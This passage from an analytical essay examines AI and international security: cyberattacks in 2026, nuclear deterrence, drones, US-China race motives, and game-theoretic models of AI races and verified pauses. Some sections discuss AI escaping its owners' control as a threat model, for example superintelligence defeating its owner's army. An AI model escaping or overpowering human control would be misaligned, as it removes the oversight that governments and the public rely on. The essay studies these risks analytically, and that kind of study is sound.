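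They therefore distinguish between gradual and abrupt gains from AI. If gains are gradual, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it can adapt to each improvement. It has a much stronger reason to attack if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. Anthropic's doubled pace is closer to fast gradual improvement than to an abrupt gain.

Turning research into military power also takes time. Fearon observes that a brilliant idea for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. These delays give a rival time to respond, as the delay between wealth and weapons did in Jervis's theory.

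The main disagreement between the first two papers in the RAND and Perry World House collection is over whether speed is good or bad for peace. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, confusing period before AGI in which each side guesses at what the other has. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, provided governments could watch one another's progress.

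Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and governments have no time to adapt. The Cold War powers spent years developing crisis hotlines and ideas such as mutual deterrence. He warns that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks, and that automated weapons could escalate a clash before any official understood what was happening.

Events in 2026 favour Brundage. Kreps assumed that governments could follow benchmark results and the size of training runs, but Anthropic's most capable models were internal, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints an explanation by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that revealing what was driving the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he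 is right, the openness Kreps wants could speed up the race as well as make it easier to follow.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The best recent evidence on attack and defence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

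The agency's annual review, published three weeks earlier, has similar findings. In the year to the end of August, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and judged 80 of them nationally significant. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing emails or the misuse of an employee's account.

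This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's software example, in which a powerful attacker gains a lot if the owner has fixed few flaws and very little if the owner has fixed nearly all of them. AI has so far greatly helped attackers against organisations that neglect their systems, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports a widening gap between these organisations and those that use AI to strengthen their defences.

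Britain has begun to use AI in this way. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used advanced AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems. But once AI finds a flaw, someone must still fix it without breaking the system, and old equipment in power stations and hospitals may be impossible to update.

These attacks don't show what would happen in a war between great powers. Criminals can move on to an easier victim, while an intelligence service may spend years on one target and look for flaws that nobody else knows about. AI can also find such flaws. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that companies and governments hurried to update their systems in late October 2026, after AI helped to discover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites rely on. The NCSC expects Britain to face AI attacks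 on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to the same article. In July, FutureScot reported, the agency had warned that advanced AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers.

A shift of that kind might still not let one country disable another. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but failed to shut down Ukrainian society. Critical systems can also be air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to get past an air gap.

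Fearon makes the less obvious point that fear of being hacked can favour peace. If each country suspects that the other has penetrated its military networks, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, so both have a reason not to start one. This depends on the fear being mutual. A country that could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems would be much more confident, and more dangerous.

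### Could AI find the submarines?

Some writers fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence close to perfect. Either would undermine assured retaliation.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but some of the research is already under way. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and scientists are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the study came out in February 2026.

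Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment, with thousands of pieces of hardware working as planned. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent if the chance for each target is 99.9 per cent, but nobody could be sure of that figure because the attacker can't rehearse the war.

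The other side would also respond. Fearon lists many things that it could do:

- It could build decoys and move its launchers at random, so that no amount of intelligence would reveal a pattern.
- It could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.
- It could overwhelm missile defences with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably.
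- It could avoid missiles altogether, by using underwater drones or by smuggling bombs into the rival's cities in advance.

Russia has already done something similar by developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Weisiger agrees with Fearon's conclusion because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that gets through can do intolerable damage.

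Fearon makes the stronger case about whether a first strike would work, but his countermeasures could make the security dilemma worse. A bomb already hidden in a rival's city deters an attack, but its owner could also use it to start a war without warning. Missiles that take no instructions after launch are safe from hackers, but nobody can call them back. A government that took these steps only to preserve its deterrent would still frighten its neighbour. Fearon accepts that restoring the ability to retaliate could be costly and dangerous. He expects the main risk to come from mutual fear in a crisis rather than from a planned attack. This is close to Brundage's warning that a state might strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail.

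The remaining disagreement is mostly about time. Fearon's countermeasures work if a country can put them in place before its rival is ready to exploit a discovery, but navies take decades to replace submarines. However, the rival would also need time to manufacture its new sensors, spread them across an ocean and connect them to weapons, all without anyone noticing. The country could probably deploy decoys and change its patrol routes sooner than that.

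### Drones and armies

Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defence in conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting make it deadlier for troops to cross the ground they want to take. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to capture. He also cites Ukraine, where each side answers the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Because anything that gives one side an advantage becomes a target, an army that relied on AI would have to replace its machines constantly, so its factories would limit what it could achieve.

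Drones have helped both attackers and defenders. They helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. In both cases the country that learned to use them early gained, so an army that adopts AI before its neighbour could have a temporary advantage even if AI favours defence in the long run.

American planners worry most about a war over Taiwan, which would be fought largely at sea and in the air. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack. American missiles could threaten Chinese forces in the same way. When each side's weapons are easy to hit, both have a reason to fire first in a crisis. As with nuclear weapons, the remedy is to disperse and hide vulnerable forces, which would make both sides safer but has to be done before the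 crisis.

### Could AI make rivals less afraid?

Kreps hopes AI could help governments avoid misunderstandings. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use a model to predict how the other side might interpret and respond to it. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of an action. She admits that models make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much.

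Fearon and Mueller are sceptical for a more basic reason. Wars are rare and depend on a huge number of hidden details, so there is little data to train a model on, and its forecasts are hard to check. A government also can't learn from a forecast of consequences whether its rival is greedy, which is its main question.

Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI model could combine scraps of public information to work out roughly what ministers had said in a private meeting. Two governments that wanted only security might then discover that they had nothing to fear from each other. But the same methods could expose the weak points in a country's defences, and Pruet and colleagues point out that better information can encourage a government to attack by convincing it that it would win.

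Outside evaluators offer a more modest way to improve assessments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. A company can admit a friendly non-profit much more easily than a foreign government's inspectors, but published assessments could at least make wild guesses about the company less common.

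Stronger defences look more promising, especially in software. When a country repairs its own code, its rivals lose a way to attack it but face no new threat. But countries run much of the same software. A government that uses AI to find a flaw could tell everyone about it, or quietly fix its own systems and keep the flaw for use against others. Publishing the flaw would be a fairly convincing sign of good intentions, since a state that planned to attack would be giving up a weapon.

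### Where AI fits in Jervis's table

AI doesn't belong in just one of Jervis's four possible worlds.

| | Who has the advantage? | Can observers tell defence from attack? | Place in Jervis's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Attackers against neglected systems, defenders against well-kept ones | Rarely, because both use the same tools | Doubly dangerous for the careless, milder for the careful |
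| **Nuclear** | The side that wants to retaliate | Mostly, because hunting submarines takes specialised forces | Doubly stable for now |
| **Conventional** | Probably the defender on land; unclear at sea and in the air | Less easily than before | A milder dilemma on land, possibly doubly dangerous around Taiwan |

The cyber row has the strongest evidence, although it comes mostly from attacks in peacetime. Cyber is also where governments can most easily move towards the milder world, by maintaining their systems. The conventional row relies heavily on evidence from Ukraine, where neither side has had AI far better than the other's.

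A mistake in the nuclear row would be the most serious. If scientists can do most of their research on detecting submarines in a data centre that also works on medicines and batteries, the warning that Jervis expected from a rival's submarine-hunting forces will come later, perhaps only when the rival puts sensors in the water. Missile submarines could then remain safe for many years while governments became steadily less confident that they were.

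## Are the United States and China racing out of fear?

A government that races out of fear would probably react to its rival's gains, and slow down if it could verify that the rival had slowed too. A greedy or ambitious government would want the largest possible lead whatever its rival did. Companies and politicians may also talk up a race because it brings them money, votes or lighter regulation. In that case, their talk would probably track lobbying and markets more closely than events in the other country.

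| What drives the race | If the rival verifiably slows down | If the country's own lead grows | When talk of a race should be loudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | The country slows down too | It can afford more caution | After the rival makes gains |
| Ambition | It carries on | It carries on | When a bigger lead seems within reach |
| Business and domestic politics | Depends on who would lose money | Depends on who would lose money | When a law, a contract or a sale of shares is at stake |

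Neither country has offered a slowdown that the other could verify, so nobody has been able to test the first prediction. The second is easier to test, but it doesn't clearly distinguish fear from ambition. Before 1914, Britain wanted little from Germany except safety, yet it insisted on having 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany.

### American policy, 2022 to 2025

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

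Under the old aim, the United States could sell China a chip once it was two generations old and still be as far ahead as it wanted to be. The new aim sets no limit on the lead, so five generations is always better than four. This aim could come from fear as well as ambition. Sullivan's reason for it was that so many other technologies depend on chips, and a country that fears what a rival could do with a cumulative resource has reason to want a wide lead.

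Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, then produced slower versions that complied with the rules. In October 2023 the department restricted those as well, so its rules still matched the speech.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered, which suggests that fear alone may not explain such projects.

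The Trump administration announced that it would pursue "global AI dominance", but it went back and forth on chip policy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Officials argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a strategic reason, but a government that was badly frightened or wanted the largest possible lead would hardly sell its rival better chips. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

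### What Americans said in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that they could coordinate a slowdown without giving up the American lead. He would not accept slowing down so much that China overtook the United States. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei warns that if Chinese projects were in the lead, they would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to avoid, and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

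CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Amodei's wish to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", almost exactly Sullivan's phrase. Amodei wants the lead for the breathing room it would give. This is close to what we would expect if fear were driving the race, because a bigger lead would allow more caution. In the terms Glaser used against Grieco, the lead is a means to safety rather than an end in itself.

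A lead the United States wants for its own safety may look like a threat to China. Bauschard points out that if the Americans were overwhelmingly ahead, Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan while they thought they still could. Chinese leaders also have some reason to doubt that the lead would be purely protective. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Amodei doesn't speak for the US government, but his company supplies it. If the United States feels safe only when it is far ahead, and China only when it isn't far behind, the two are in what Jervis called a deep security dilemma, which better communication can't solve.

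Members of Congress used China mainly as an argument in a domestic dispute. When Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards, he replied that rushing them into law would lose the race to China and threaten every American. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese. Neither man was responding to anything new China had done.

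President Trump gave the clearest evidence against fear as the main motive. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because, he said, it was well ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him saying that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to others. A government racing out of fear should find it easier to slow down when it has a comfortable lead, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to.

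Three days later he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. At the same event, he said there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This belief would justify both motives, because if the runner-up gets nothing, winning is worth a great deal and losing is terrible.

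However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump feels freer to approve discussions with China because he believes America is ahead. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet when he described the plans on 10 November. The level of fear therefore seems to explain America's willingness to talk better than its refusal to slow down.

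### What China has said and done

Chinese officials talk about AI as a shared danger much more often than American officials do. In June 2026 Xi warned of a "loss of control" of the technology, and in July he said countries must work together to keep it under human control. He repeated the point at the White House in September. Before that meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

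Even so, Beijing has rejected calls to slow down because it regards the idea as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance", Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News. In response to Amodei, the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. China made similar complaints before the current argument over pacing. In February 2025, the Foreign Ministry responded to a speech by Vice President JD Vance by objecting to the politicisation of technology, according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*.

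Trump has the opposite suspicion. He said in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because America is ahead. Which side should be suspicious depends on who would slow down. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If both stop for a year, the United States keeps that lead, which is what Beijing objects to. If only the United States stops, China ends the year five months ahead, which is what Trump objects to. So both governments can fear a slowdown without misunderstanding each other, as long as they have different slowdowns in mind.

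On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

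The draft may be a copy of the American controls, made for bargaining, or a sign that China now has technology it thinks worth protecting. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't gain a technological chokepoint over it. This is a fear of being cut off from supplies rather than of being conquered. A government with this fear would build its own chip industry even if it thought superintelligence was impossible.

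### How large is the American lead?

In September, Trump said the American lead was a year or more, and that some people say two. He didn't say how he or they had measured it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the abilities of AI models, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

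Even this estimate is only a rough guide to late 2026. It is nearly a year old, and it compares publicly available models. American companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so the gap between laboratories could be wider. For buyers, the gap may be narrower, because Chinese models are often cheaper and, according to the Associated Press, just as capable by some measures.

The gap may also depend partly on American companies' security. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. A company can catch up cheaply by learning from a rival's model, but once it draws level it no longer has a better model to learn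 from. If distillation explains much of China's progress, China is less likely to overtake the United States than its speed in catching up suggests.

If Amodei is right that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, the size of the lead limits how much the United States can slow down for safety. A seven-month lead would allow a delay of at most seven months, while the lead Trump estimates would allow up to a year and a half. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would not slow down in either case.

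A country can also lead in models without leading in everything else that AI requires. Bauschard notes that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while China uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to another. The United States is further ahead in physical infrastructure than in models. It has more than ten times as many data centres as China by available estimates, although the counts vary because sources define a data centre differently.

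### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that China is not racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not seem, at least in public, to be talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race.

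The Chinese government's plans for its own economy support them. In August 2025 it published a plan called AI Plus, which aims to spread AI agents and AI-equipped devices to more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet these targets for AI use with models well behind the best. China has also spent far less than the United States. Stanford University's AI Index counted $109 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 and about $9 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out a good deal of government money.

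China's handling of American chips also suggests that it worries more about depending on the United States than about losing a race to superintelligence. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, shortly after Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell it again. Refusing the chips might reduce China's dependence by helping its own chipmakers, but a government that expected the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the world would presumably take every useful chip it could get.

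There is also growing evidence on the other side. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The month before, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, had said that superintelligence was his firm's ultimate goal. The draft export controls also weaken the point that China lacks technology controls, though their exemptions for open-source models leave the country far from the secrecy of a weapons programme.

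It is hard to tell a country that can't race from one that doesn't want to. American rules have kept the best chips out of China since 2022, so low spending and a preference for practical uses may reflect what Chinese companies can buy. China's refusal of the H20 is weak evidence that it chose restraint, because Nvidia had deliberately made that chip inferior. The evidence would be stronger if the United States sold its best chips freely and China still didn't use them to build much larger models. China could also have a secret programme, but a chip shortage and satellite surveillance would make a large one difficult to run.

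On balance, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues seem right about the Chinese government. There is little public evidence that its leaders have organised the country around being first to superintelligence, although China competes hard to sell AI, use it and make its own chips. In February 2026 Alex Capri, who lectures in Singapore, described both countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. If that is their motive, they are closer to a trust dilemma, and an American government that believed China wasn't racing would have less reason to race.

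### Who gains from talk of a race?

Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying for a race. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to profit from the response. Some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Doing so would also benefit Meta.

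Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for encouraging a "race to the bottom" on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees and applies the criticism to Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when the essay appeared. The company was telling people that it could compete for $30 trillion of potential revenue. Karpf argues that a few unregulated companies chasing customers and investors are enough to produce the worst outcomes, even without competition from China.

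If business explains the talk, companies' views on China should depend on what they sell, and to some extent they do. Nvidia has earned billions of dollars from Chinese customers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in April 2026 that American and Chinese researchers were not talking because of "our current attitude about China as an adversary". Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it supports restrictions on the chips its competitors need. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) again calls both for coordination with China on safety and for the United States to maintain its export controls.

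Self-interest doesn't show that an argument is wrong, and it is a poor explanation for some of what has happened. Amodei is asking for rules that would also slow his own company, though a company in the lead may lose less from a slowdown than its competitors would. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 are harder to explain this way, because a government acting for business would not have imposed rules that cost one of America's most valuable companies a large market. Business interests explain the later loosening of the controls much better, since the government took a share of the revenue.

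The most recent rules show the same mixture. On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying that one wouldn't want to insult China just before a visit. Bessent said he was frustrated with the Commerce Department for delaying restrictions on certain Nvidia chips.

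That week Trump also suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This would restore something like the policy Sullivan abandoned in 2022, under which the United States kept the newest chips and sold older ones. It would fall far short of maintaining the largest possible lead, and it seems inconsistent with Trump's claim that there will probably be no second place.

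American policy seems to come from a government whose departments want different things. Security officials have pushed for controls, companies have opposed the ones that cost them sales, and the president has traded controls away for revenue and good relations while talking of victory. Fear plays a part, but a unified government acting out of fear would have been more consistent.

Beijing can't rely on that inconsistency. China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied with the new chip rule and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. Lee asks what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, even if China isn't racing now. A story that companies spread to win lighter regulation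 could then lead China to start racing, because Chinese planners have to respond to the chip rules whatever their motive.

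## What could make it safe to stop racing?

The winner of a race to superintelligence could still lose control of it. If both governments thought this danger was large enough, each would want both countries to stop, and would stop if it were confident enough that the other would too. If they thought the danger was small, the fear of falling behind would keep them racing. Several models of AI races compare these two fears.

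### Does a shared danger outweigh the fear of losing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random ability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

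Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose abilities can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.5.

| | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1)** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Less enmity makes the race safer but, surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about them can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, while a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

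The model's weakest assumption is that nothing can be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. A disaster that killed everyone would count the same as the enemy's success. The shared danger can make teams more careful, but it can never outweigh the fear of losing.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept this ranking of outcomes but let luck affect who wins. Their measure of decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. If two states are level and one gives up a tenth of full safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and to 88 per cent when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their main example, between bitter rivals, letting each state see the other's capability makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above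 6.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind but didn't know by how much, so it hurried. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40. Better information would have calmed that race. But information can also start a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Americans could see that they were only slightly behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because nobody can measure how decisive either race was.

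Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the race is a trust dilemma because winning it would endanger the winner. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. To gain such an advantage, the AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If it did succeed, the few people in charge of the project could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

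In their illustrative payoffs, a government gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. By the threshold formula, holding back is the better choice if the government is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will do the same.

Yet Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear of China leads the US to build superintelligence. American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they build. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. If the chance of losing control were 40 per cent, they would need only 60 per cent confidence. So even if Katzke and Futerman are right about which game this is, the trust needed to hold back depends on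 a danger that nobody can measure.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let that danger vary and treat the frontrunner and the laggard separately. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. A state that pauses removes this risk but slows down. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state, where *C* can be more than 1. The table uses their formulas and assumes that the loser gets nothing and that luck plays a fairly small part in the race. The confidence figures come from the threshold formula.

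| Cost of a catastrophe (*C*) | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner wins 80% of the time if both act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Trust dilemma: each pauses if at least 61% confident in the other | Both race |
| 5 | Trust dilemma: each pauses if at least 20% confident | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The shared danger outweighs the incentive to race only if the states think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The effect of a lead depends on *C*. When *C* is 2.5, evenly matched states could agree to pause, but a laggard that is far behind would not, because it could raise its chance of winning from 20 to 53 per cent by racing while the frontrunner pauses. When *C* is 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then finds the danger too great to race alone. In a narrow range around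 3, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues draw the 15 per cent, a rough figure, from surveys of AI researchers. The model's definition of a pause is a more serious weakness. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, its AI is certain to be safe. Neither country could win during a real moratorium, so the model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be.

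Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a race between two firms. The firms always race when the risk is low and never race when it is high. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If governments are in this middle range, they can make stopping safer by reducing the loss from being the only one to stop, or by raising their confidence that the other side will stop too.

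### Verification

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Verification raises confidence, and inspectors need not be perfect if a government only needs them to remove the gain from cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race. If inspectors catch 32 per cent of cheats in time, cheating is worth an average of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

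Inspections that deter a calculating rival may still not reassure a frightened government. If the government is 40 per cent confident that its rival is complying, a clean report from inspectors who catch one cheat in three raises its confidence only to 50 per cent. A clean report from inspectors who catch seven in ten raises it to 69 per cent.

The inspectors' task gets harder the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. If it kept working in secret, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from learning from the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret project could catch up in less than six months. Inspectors would then have to find cheating about twice as fast. With Gan's figures, the inspections are worth their cost for just under 19 months.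 If they cost half as much, they are worth it for almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, they are never worth it. Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, calls for a pause of five years.

Gan assumes these values, so the dates matter less than the trend. The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat, even though the leader in Gan's simulation resumes work and still finishes first. Growth in chips shortens the warning time, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

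Inspectors may also learn too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often exposes military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for this reason. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think arms control would be easier for superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a government could keep separate from the computers running its military AI. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Events since then have weakened their argument. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research, and an inspector who only counted chips would have missed that help.

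Drexler favours structured transparency, which means letting a rival learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. For example, a sealed computer in a Chinese data centre could read the logs of every chip, report whether any training run had exceeded the agreed limit, and then erase what it had read. American inspectors would get a yes or a no without seeing the models. This protects secrets better than ordinary inspection, but both countries would need to check that neither had tampered with the computer and that the host hadn't faked the logs. The computer also couldn't report on an undeclared data centre.

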